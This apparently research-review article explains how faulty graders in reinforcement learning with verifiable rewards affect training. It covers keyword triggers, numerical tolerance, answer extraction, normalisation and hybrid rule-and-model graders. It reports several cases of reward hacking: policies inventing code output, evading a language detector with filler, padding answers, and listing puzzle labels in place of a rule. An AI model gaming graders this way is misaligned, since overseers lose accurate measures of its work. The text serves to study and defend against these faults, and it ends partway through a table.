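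Tolerance did even more harm to a model that already calculated fairly well. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, training collapsed at every threshold except the smallest, 0.0001, where it reached a plateau. The researchers' explanation is that such a model already produces nearly correct answers, so rewarding them encourages no improvement. That would explain a lack of progress, but not obviously a decline. A threshold of 0.0001 is not unusually loose. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports a maths grader with exactly this relative tolerance, which accepts every off-by-one answer once the reference answer reaches 10,000.

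### Why one keyword stalled training and another destroyed it

The graders that accepted "Certainly" and "python" had the same kind of fault, but the policies responded differently. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly solved the problem correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. In one example, it gave about −33.05 as the answer to the sum above. It had no way to run the code, so rewarding the keyword also rewarded a method that doesn't work.

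To measure this difference, the researchers defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t, the property that makes the grader accept a wrong answer:

$$C(t) = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and each A* is the advantage one of those answers would have under a perfect grader. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than others for the same problem, and negative if they tend to be worse. In the square problem, each correct answer had an advantage of +1.29 under a perfect grader, and each wrong one had −0.77. A word that appeared in two correct answers and one wrong one would have a conditional advantage of (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77)/3, or about 0.60.

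The researchers tested the idea with three-word phrases. They sampled 9,216 answers from untrained OLMo and picked phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. For each of 51 phrases, they trained a separate model with a grader that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase that the grader accepts | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final oracle reward |
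|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Training plateaued for phrases with a positive conditional advantage, whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct solutions. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. "Let me verify" disappeared from the answers, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt's instructions, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

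A result by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, suggests why frequency matters. They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact average update. Let G, H and N stand for correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, and let s̄ with each subscript be the average direction in which the parameters must move to make that class more likely. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then q grows exactly when

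$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and increases with q, because wrongly accepted answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share. The more common they are, the more the update reinforces them. The first term can have either sign. It is negative if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes wrongly accepted answers less likely relative to correct ones. That is plausible for a trigger with a negative conditional advantage, because its answers resemble failed attempts. In that case, the first term can outweigh the second while the trigger is rare, and the error disappears. Once the trigger is common, the second term outweighs the first. In Moya's simulations, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and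 fell throughout at 50%.

The effect also depends on how reliably the grader rewards the trigger. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the keyword at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends on a perfect grader's verdicts, not on how often the faulty grader rewards the trigger. A simpler explanation is that correct answers always earn 1, so once the average reward in a group exceeds 0.5, a trigger that works half the time earns less than the group average, on average.

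Some triggers are hard for a model to learn to produce. A grader that accepted every answer within a certain range of lengths mostly just delayed learning, and the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 throughout. Training came closer to a plateau when the range was wide or lay near 300, the average length that clean training produces anyway.

Conditional advantage is useful for explaining outcomes but limited as a forecast, because it requires trusted verdicts on a sample of answers and a guess about which trigger to look for. The phrase experiment also covered only triggers already present in at least 5% of answers.

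### What consistent rejection teaches

In the table above, consistently rejecting a format did almost no harm, because the policy stopped using that format. With OLMo, the grader that rejected answers with a displayed formula did 13 points less harm than one that rejected half of the correct answers at random, since a policy cannot learn to avoid random rejections.

The researchers also tested a more extreme case, a grader that rejected every answer in English. The false negative rate began close to 1, so J was close to 0, and the theory of random errors would predict hardly any learning. But the grader accepted a few correct answers. Their advantages were large, and the false negative rate soon fell. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept to English but inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both improved at arithmetic, though after a longer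 delay than with the format rule.

Accuracy alone does not measure the unwanted side effects of such a grader, such as a model switching to Chinese or padding its answers with filler. These side effects can also interact with other faults in the grader. When the grader rejected English and also accepted wrong non-English answers containing "Certainly", Qwen was only delayed, because its Chinese answers rarely contained the word, while OLMo collapsed completely.

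False negatives do more harm when the policy can't avoid them. If a grader rejects every answer in a domain, the policy can't improve there through its rewards. Egashira and colleagues argue this but don't test it in a separate experiment.

The same can happen with answer forms that the problem requires. A policy can write "12" instead of "12 cm", but if the answer is an interval, every correct rollout has to give an interval. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly grading errors cluster in about 25,000 groups of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The overall correlation within groups was 0.53, so eight rollouts gave about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was about 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots, but almost zero for answers with units. This fits the distinction between forms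 the problem requires and forms the policy chooses, though Xin notes that some of the clustering may come from the shared difficulty of each problem.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared overly generous and overly harsh graders outside maths and code in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their 4-billion-parameter policy had to name the facts that made a security rule allow or block a request, and a program could compute exactly which facts mattered. One grader gave credit for naming enough facts but deducted nothing for irrelevant ones. The policy padded its lists with irrelevant facts, and the grader's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A grader that checked only the allow-or-block decision soon accepted every answer, leaving 137 of 150 training steps without a signal.

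For the same amount of misranking (preferring the worse of two answers), harsh graders did less than half as much damage as generous ones. That ratio is uncertain, and harsh grading could still do harm. With the heaviest noise, which mostly lowered scores, the true score ended at 0.641, as low as in the runs with padding.

### Occasional use of a trusted grader

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of a trusted grader is enough when using it at every step is impractical. For numerical tolerance and for "Certainly", using the perfect grader in one step out of ten removed most of the plateau, leaving mainly a delay in learning. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect grader in every second step.

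In most cases the policy kept using the trigger. The false positive rate still rose to 1 on the faulty grader's steps, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once the faulty grader accepts everything, its steps produce no update, so the policy in effect trains only on the trusted steps. Ten steps of rollouts then produce roughly one step of learning. The faulty grader's reward also still can't be used to measure progress.

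Moya and colleagues instead used trusted verdicts to correct the model during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere. After ordinary GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers in each round and added a correction that made the audited wrong answers less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. With this correction, 95.2% of answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

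This targets the bad habit directly, unlike alternation, but it was tested under favourable conditions. The test involved only one simple shortcut, which the researchers had taught the model beforehand, so there were plenty of examples for the audits to find.

Moya and colleagues also prove that some outside check is necessary. If two definitions of correctness differ only on answers that the grader accepts, training produces the same record under both, so no analysis of rewards, gradients or rollouts can show which definition is true without further information about correctness.

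### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Egashira's faults were artificial, but a simple grader for logic puzzles had a similar weakness built into its design. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that predicts their direction. If train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be valid, so the grader applies the submitted rule to the trains and checks whether the predicted directions are right. It therefore also accepts "Train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which only lists the answers.

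The researchers detected such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same submission again. A real rule still works after renaming, but a list fails because its names no longer refer to anything. The test also catches the submissions that hid the list inside a formula that looked like a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1 or ...".

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, whereas the larger GPT-5 used it on 4 of all 1,000. GPT-5-mini used it more than 80 times at high reasoning effort but never at low effort. Models without RLVR never used it. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so the researchers had to assume which of its models had undergone RLVR. The open Olmo family allows a cleaner comparison. Olmo 3 32B never used the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement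 learning, used it 13 times.

A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the simple grader and one with a stricter grader that included the renaming test. Under the simple grader, the reward and the true score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the true score levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. Under the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero. They ran the experiment once per grader, but the divergence was large.

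This is a plateau in Egashira's terms, but it starts much later. The released Olmo 3 7B never used the shortcut on the 1,000 puzzles, so measuring the false positive rate on the starting model's answers would probably have given a value near zero. Most shortcuts appeared on hard puzzles. One possible reason is that when correct answers are rare, GRPO gives a single accepted rollout a very large advantage, whether it contains a rule or a list.

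### Wrong reference answers

A grader can also err consistently because its reference answer is wrong, which makes J zero or negative for that problem. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the harm with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The wrong references in *Spurious Rewards* were the model's own answers to a set of maths problems that had been marked wrong. At least 16.4% of these answers turned out to be right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one stored reference, and in other cases the matching rules did not match an equivalent form. This helps explain why earlier training on supposedly wrong answers had worked so well.

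After removing the correct answers, Zhu and Kang trained a model on 12,769 problems with only wrong reference answers. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained with correct references, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on newer competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When half the references were wrong, five modified training algorithms didn't fix the problem, including one that corrects for known error rates and was given the true rate.

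Gupta and Joshi count wrong reference answers among the errors that a policy can't exploit, because each one rewards a different answer and no single habit works on every problem. They also include the naturally weak MBPP tests studied in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems. With wrong references, however, the policy earned about two and a half times as much reward as with correct ones, because the references matched mistakes that it already tended to make. Training therefore rewarded its existing errors even without a trick to discover, and its answers became less varied. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

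Human mistakes were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

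## Writing the rule that matches a final answer

A grader that matches final answers has to find the answer in the rollout, put it into a standard form and compare it with the reference answer. How these steps are programmed can change a score more than the choice of model does. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B answers, with eight answers for each problem.

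| Where the rule looks | How it compares | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line starting "Answer:" | as text | 18.55% | 5.00% |
| That line, or else a box | as text | 78.15% | 73.33% |
| A box or a recognisable expression | with symbolic algebra | 96.35% | 75.83% |

Qwen3 was prompted to write an "Answer:" line, but it had learned in earlier training to put its answer in a box and often wrote only the box. If the third rule grades correctly, the first rule rejects about four out of five correct answers on MATH-500.

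The gain from the second rule to the third comes mostly from how answers are compared. A text match rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, and 2√2 when it is √8. The gain on AIME is only 2.5 points, probably because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, which have few other common written forms. The comparison rule therefore matters much more for some training problems than for others.

### Where to look for the answer

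The strictest extraction rule requires a tag before the answer. *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, a guide to the open training library verl, gives a GSM8K example in which the policy must write its answer after four hash signs. The grader seldom extracts the wrong number under this rule, because the policy marks which number is its answer. The typical error is a false negative, in which the grader rejects a correct answer because it lacks the tag.

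Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had this problem on its public leaderboard. The old rule accepted a maths answer only inside the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It found no answer in a rollout that ended "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company rescored all 3,751 models with a more flexible grader. The average model was credited with 61 more of the 1,324 problems, and the scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. A looser rule can also raise scores by accepting wrong answers. Hugging Face gives examples of repaired errors but no false positive rate.

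Boxes work well as tags because many maths models already use them. NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)*, a guide to running maths benchmarks, describes a setup where the prompt requests a boxed answer and the grader reads the last box in the solution. Reading only the last box fails when the policy splits its answer across several. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a model put a problem's ten whole-number solutions into two boxes of five. One grader accepted this answer and another rejected it. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction rule alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

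A last-number rule takes the final number in the text and needs no tag. It works for GSM8K, where every answer is a number, but if a rollout ends "So Ana needs 12 boxes for the 30 guests", the rule extracts 30 instead of 12. It can also produce false positives, because a rollout that is cut off partway through still has a last number, which may happen to equal the reference answer. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) leaves this rule out of its MATH grader for that reason, and accepts only a box or an explicit "the final answer is". The training library XTuner offers both a strict rule with hash signs and a flexible last-number rule. It searches only the last 300 characters of a long rollout to save time, so a policy that adds a long check after its answer can push the answer out of range.

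The most lenient rule passes a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text, including the working. If the reference is 12, "half of 24 is 12, so the total is 14" wrongly passes. This error is most likely when the reference is a small number, since a 2 or a 3 appears in almost any working.

A policy can also exploit containment by writing more. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine, and with a containment reward the models often produced long answers that included irrelevant material along with the correct answer. The reward in *MaskSearch* (2025) was the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response. The model padded its responses, and when the researchers penalised length, it listed several candidate answers within the limit. A list of candidate numbers would get past a containment grader in the same way, although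 neither experiment was about mathematics.

### Strict and loose checks in OpenAI's guide

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers who fine-tune or evaluate its models, offers strict and loose matching as settings of one string check.

| Operation | Accepts the text if it | With reference 12 |
|---|---|---|
| eq | equals the reference, including capitals | rejects "x = 12" |
| neq | differs from the reference | accepts "x = 12" |
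| like | contains the reference | accepts "−12" and "112" |
| ilike | contains it, ignoring capitals | accepts "−12" and "112" |

The guide recommends these checks for simple answers, such as a city name or a yes or no. Containment is risky even for simple answers, because if the reference is "no", ilike accepts "I do not know", where both "not" and "know" contain "no".

OpenAI also offers text similarity scores, which suit prose better than mathematics. "1/2" and "0.5" are equal but have no characters in common, while "12" and "−12" are different numbers but differ in text only by a sign. The guide's sample Python grader uses a fuzzy text match that strips punctuation first, so it would give −12 full marks when the correct answer is 12. Developers can instead write their own Python function, which can use SymPy, an open-source algebra library included in OpenAI's environment.

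OpenAI is withdrawing these tools. Its *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for the evaluation platform, and existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Anyone who writes a grader still has to choose between an exact match, as in `eq`, and a looser one, as in `like`.

### Three extraction rules on the same 500 rollouts

In June 2026 a developer published a small test that can be used to compare extraction rules directly. The very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote solutions to 500 GSM8K problems after being told to put its final answer between answer tags. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each solution and identified the answer the small model had actually reached. Haiku and the developer agreed on 48 of the 50 solutions that the developer labelled by hand, and both disagreements were the developer's mistakes.

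By this standard, 140 of the 500 solutions were correct and 360 were wrong. The developer's counts give these error rates.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 57 | 5 | 15.8% | 3.6% | 0.81 |
| Last number | 5 | 12 | 1.4% | 8.6% | 0.90 |
| Required tag | 2 | 96 | 0.6% | 68.6% | 0.31 |

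The tag rule did badly because the untrained model used the tags in fewer than half of its solutions, and the rule rejected correct answers that lacked them. A policy can learn to avoid these false negatives by using the tags, but it can also learn to exploit containment's false positives. The J values therefore describe the rules only at the start of training and could change a great deal as the policy learns.

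The developer then trained the model on 100 problems, with eight rollouts each, and tracked both tag use and accuracy (by the last-number rule).

| Reward | Tag use, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Containment only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% containment, 30% tags | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the tags-only reward, the model learned to use the tags every time but lost nearly all of its accuracy at arithmetic. The developer says this happened because, once every rollout has the tags, all rewards are equal and nothing protects accuracy. That explains why accuracy didn't recover, but most of the fall came in the first 20 steps, while the model was still learning the format. A rollout with careless working earned as much as a careful one, and the tags may have been easier to produce without the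 working.

The containment reward gave no credit for tags, and the model almost stopped using them. A later evaluation that counts only tagged answers would score this model near zero, although its accuracy had risen. The combined reward improved both measures.

Even a small bonus for format can have a large effect under GRPO. The verl grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. If all eight rollouts are wrong and four have the right format, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05. The advantages are +1 and −1, just as if four rollouts had been correct and four wrong. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training a model for science and maths teaching, avoids this by multiplying the accuracy reward by the format reward, so that a wrong answer gets no reward for its format.

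The developer also trained one model with each extraction rule as the reward and tested the models on 50 problems. The model trained with the tag rule scored 0.48, the containment model and the untrained model both scored 0.46, and the last-number model scored 0.32, even though the last-number rule had measured answers best. One run per rule and 50 test problems are too few to rank the rules as rewards. The gap between 0.48 and 0.46 is a single problem, and sampling error alone is about 0.14 either way. When the developer tested the models with random sampling instead of always taking the most likely word, the tag model came last.

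The tag model's training reward was misleading too. It rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but tag use rose from 0.417 to 0.890 over the same period. About 24% of tagged answers were correct at the start and 30% at the end. More frequent tags alone would have raised the reward to about 0.21, so roughly two-thirds of the increase came from the model using the tags more often.

### Putting answers into a standard form

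Normalisation rewrites the extracted answer and the reference in a common style before the grader compares them, so that "12." matches "12". A typical normaliser removes spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop, and replaces variants of the same command in LaTeX (the typesetting language that models use for formulas) with a single form.

Each further step can also remove something that matters. If the grader deletes units, "12 cm" matches 12, but so does "12 m", even when the question asked for centimetres. If it deletes every comma, "1,200" correctly becomes 1200, but the pair "1,2" becomes 12. If it converts 10% to 0.1, it rejects a correct "10%" wherever the dataset stores the reference as 10.

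*Entropy Regularization* normalises both answers under two sets of conventions and accepts a match under either. This reduces false negatives, but a mistaken match under either set produces a false positive.

How much a grader should repair a malformed answer also depends on whether it is used to evaluate a finished model or to train one. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used library for checking maths answers, can read the broken command "frac13" as 1/3. This is reasonable in evaluation, since the intended answer is evidently a third, but the library's guide advises switching such repairs off in training so that only valid LaTeX is rewarded. Strict grading does little harm there, because the policy can learn to write the command properly.

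### Comparing text, numbers and expressions

Exact match, the strictest comparison, accepts very few wrong answers if the extraction and the reference answer are correct, but it rejects every equivalent form that normalisation misses.

A numerical comparison converts both answers to decimals and accepts a small difference, because some numbers, such as 1/3, have no exact decimal form. *Entropy Regularization* uses a tolerance of 0.000001, so 0.3333333 passes for 1/3 and 0.3333 fails. Whether 0.3333 should fail depends on the precision the question requires.

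A symbolic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and accepts the answer if the result simplifies to zero. It accepts x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)², which no practical list of text replacements would cover. Some expressions take extremely long to simplify, and *Entropy Regularization* stops each attempt after five seconds, so a correct but complicated answer can be rejected because it exceeds the time limit.

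Symbolic comparison can also produce false positives by accepting an unfinished answer that equals the finished one. If the question is 37 × 48, a grader that simplifies both sides accepts "37 × 48" and does the multiplication itself. Math-Verify guards against one version of this by default, rejecting the answer 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2). Otherwise, a policy told to solve an inequality could earn the reward by copying the question. However, this safeguard also rejects 1 < x < 2 when the policy has correctly derived it from a harder inequality.

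Many graders, including those in *Aryabhata 2* and *Entropy Regularization*, try these comparisons in a cascade, one after another, and accept the answer at the first success. A cascade accepts any answer that one of its stages accepts, however strict the others are, so adding a stage can only lower the false negative rate and raise the false positive rate.

### Testing graders on rewritten answers

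In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin tested graders on rewritten reference answers rather than on models' solutions. The audit starts from 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from existing maths datasets and 2,000 that Xin invented because some forms, such as sets and intervals, are rare in those datasets. A script then rewrote each answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. A grader that rejects such a rewrite has made a false negative, so nobody needs to judge the case. Other rewrites, such as adding 1, do change the meaning, and a grader that accepts one of these has made a false positive. With 43 kinds of rewrite and four graders, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

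Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the grader was meant to handle that form of answer. By this measure, the graders' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Each rate leaves out the forms that the grader was not meant to handle, although Xin describes the range as a spread on identical inputs. With the paper's counts for those forms, readers can calculate acceptance over all 31,266 equivalent rewrites.

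| Grader | Accepted, claimed forms only | Accepted, all equivalent rewrites | Crashed or timed out, claimed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Cascade of text, number and algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 41.7% | 0% |

On the same rewrites, the text clean-up and the cascade perform almost the same. The two Math-Verify configurations do differ, disagreeing on 49.9% of the rewrites.

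Xin recorded crashes separately from rejections and found that the cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite it didn't crash on. More than half of the crashes came from unreduced fractions such as 2/4, and it crashed on every set. If training code scores a crash as 0, the policy receives the same signal as for a rejection, but the developer has to repair the parser rather than loosen the comparison. Counting crashes as rejections can also make a grader look more accurate than it is, since one that crashes on every wrong set would appear to have a false positive rate of zero.

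Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures with LaTeX extraction and 74.1% with plain expressions. These shares are high partly because about half of all the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. But with LaTeX extraction, Math-Verify also rejected those rewrites far more often, at 37.2% compared with about 3% for all the others, though it did equally badly on the small group of sets.

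Some of the rejections may come from the way the audit called the library, so the results may exaggerate its weakness in normal use. According to its guide, Math-Verify combines LaTeX and plain-expression extraction by default, and it finds LaTeX only inside dollar signs, a box or a similar marker. Xin tested the two kinds of extraction separately and did not explain how the rewrites were marked.

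Xin also notes that models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so the percentages don't estimate recall during training. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based maths graders had an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on answers that models wrote. The audit is useful because it can find faults on an ordinary computer before training starts.

### Why off-by-one answers pass from 10,000 upward

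The cascade had one fault in the other direction. Its numerical stage allowed a relative error of up to 0.0001, so an answer a passed for a reference r if

$$|a - r| \le 0.0001\,|r|$$

The permitted error grows with the reference answer. It is 0.05 for a reference of 500 and 0.9 for 9,000, so in both cases a whole-number answer still has to be exact. At 10,000 it reaches 1, so the grader also accepts 9,999 and 10,001. At 250,000 the grader accepts anything from 249,975 to 250,025.

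Xin's measurements match the arithmetic. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate of 16.0% is not very informative, because it depends only on how many large references the test included. The fault would not appear on a dataset with small answers, but on large counting problems, where being off by one is a typical mistake, the cascade would reward that mistake every time.

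A smaller relative tolerance only raises the number at which off-by-one answers start to pass. At 0.000001, they pass from 1,000,000 upward. A fixed tolerance below 1 never accepts a whole number that is off by one, but it can be far too loose for small quantities. With a tolerance of 0.01, an answer of 0 passes for a reference of 0.002. For whole-number references, it is safer to compare exactly and skip the tolerance stage.

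### An order of work

Normalisation comes first because many of its errors are easy to fix. Deleting a trailing full stop or line break carries almost no risk of accepting a wrong answer. To test normalisation with Xin's method, the developer uses the grader to compare every reference answer with itself and with a few harmless rewrites. The developer logs crashes separately and repairs whatever fails.

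The next step is to constrain the answer's format in the prompt, so that the grader has fewer forms to recognise. The prompt can specify a single box, an exact fraction in lowest terms, or a length in centimetres without the unit. The extraction rule should then read the answer only from the place the prompt specifies. If a model already tends strongly to box its answers, asking for a box is easier than requiring an "Answer:" line.

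Even when the rule matches the prompt, it needs checking again later, because training changes how the policy writes. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also scored Qwen3-8B after it was trained to write shorter solutions. On MATH-500, the model's score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the "Answer:" rule but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under the symbolic rule. The model had started to write the requested line, often without a box, and the symbolic rule missed some of those answers. A second pass that also read the "Answer:" line recovered 3.2 points, almost all of the drop.

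Tolerance is the last setting to add, and only for problems whose answers are measurements or rounded decimals. It is the riskiest of these settings in training, since Egashira and colleagues found that policies learn to give answers within the permitted range instead of calculating exactly. The problem's wording can set the limit. If it asks for two decimal places and the exact value is 79.637, the grader can store 79.64 as the reference and accept only that value.

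## Adding a model to recover wrongly rejected answers

If a problem asks for an angle and the reference answer is π/4, a rollout that ends in 45° is correct, but a rule that compares the two expressions rejects it. A language model given both answers can usually identify them as equivalent. Several research groups have therefore added a model to a rule-based grader to recheck rejected answers. The model recovers correct answers, but it also accepts some wrong ones, and the policy may learn to produce those.

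### How much the rules miss

Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based graders on model-written answers. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four maths collections and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The table gives each grader's recall on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model.

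| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (mostly text matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math (parses formulas) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify (parses formulas) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Precision was about 99% or higher throughout. The text matcher alone had an average recall of 86%, though the paper gives this figure for rules in general. The two graders that parse formulas missed about half as many correct answers as the text matcher.

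The graders' recall was lower on answers from models that reason at length than on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. The subject of the questions affected recall more. On WebInstruct-Verified, a collection of questions from fields such as physics and finance, recall was 35% for the verl grader, 58% for the Qwen-Math grader and 47% for Math-Verify.

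In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited a much larger set. They sampled four solutions to each of about 250,000 problems from Big-Math, a maths training collection, and graded them with a rule-based program called Prime Verifier. It rejected 226,000 solutions that contained a boxed answer. The team rechecked these with two language models and counted a rejection as an error only if both models judged the answer correct. By this measure, 87,000 of the rejections (38.5%) were errors.

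The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as over 38% of all the model's responses. The rule wrongly rejected about 9% of roughly a million solutions, so its false negative rate was at least about 10%, in line with Huang's figures.

The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer. One question asks whether a slow clock or a stopped clock shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is a full sentence, and the rule rejected a rollout that answered "stopped". Formatting and notation were the next most common causes, and better normalisation can fix some of the errors they produce.

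Xu and colleagues also measured the lost signal during training on 5,000 hard problems, with eight rollouts each. Early in training, the rule rejected all eight rollouts for 50% of the problems, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. The policy had therefore solved 15% of the problems at least once without earning any reward. The gap narrowed later in training.

The rule wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts over the whole run. The team's choice of problems probably raised this figure. They picked problems with low pass rates, and some of those pass rates came from the same rule-based grader. If a model solves a problem but the rule rejects its answers, the problem looks hard, so a difficulty filter tends to select it.

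### The rule decides first

Both teams combine a rule and a model in the same order:

1. The rule compares the extracted answer with the reference. If the rule accepts, the rollout gets a reward of 1 and grading stops.
2. If the rule rejects, the model receives the extracted answer and the reference, in some versions with the question, and decides whether they agree.
3. The rollout gets 1 if the model accepts and 0 if it rejects.

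Like any extra stage in a cascade, the model can only turn rejections into acceptances.

The order protects easy cases from the model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. When it graded alone, it accepted only 76% of correct answers, because small models sometimes overthink simple comparisons.

Among the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the model accepted 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Adding the model to Math-Verify lowered overall precision only from 99.5% to 98.0% and raised recall from 92.9% to 95.7%.

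Precision stays high because most of the accepted answers still come from the rule. As an example with similar numbers, suppose 750 of 1,000 rollouts are correct. The rule accepts 698 of them and rejects the other 52, along with all 250 wrong answers. The model then accepts 26 of the 52 rejected correct answers and 12 of the 250 wrong ones. In total, the grader accepts 736 answers, of which 724, or 98%, are correct.

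This only works if the policy is usually right. In the example, the model accepts about 5% of wrong answers. If only 50 of the 1,000 rollouts are correct, it accepts about 46 of the 950 wrong ones, and barely half of the rewarded answers are correct.

J is a fairer basis for comparison here. Let f₋ and f₊ be the rule's false negative and false positive rates. Let ρ be the share of wrongly rejected answers that the model recovers, and φ the share of rightly rejected answers that it accepts. Then

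$$J_{\text{hybrid}} = J_{\text{rule}} + f_-\,\rho - (1 - f_+)\,\varphi$$

In the example, f₋ is 0.07, f₊ is 0 and ρ is 0.5, so the model raises J only if φ is below 3.5%. At a φ of about 5%, J falls from 0.93 to 0.92, so adding the model would not be worthwhile if errors were random.

### What the second check gained in training

The hybrid still improved training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and 57.3% with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. The hybrid's lead did not shrink as training went on. However, each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the 2.3-point gap is only moderately strong evidence that the hybrid is better.

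One likely reason for the gain is that the rule's errors cluster by problem, as Xin found. Where the rule rejects every correct rollout, recovering even half of them makes the problem usable again. The model's false positives do less harm than J implies if they are scattered over many wrong answers.

For the second check, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on 159,000 labelled examples to answer only "True" or "False". This grader, TinyV, checked only the answers that Prime Verifier rejected. The table compares training with and without TinyV.

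| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
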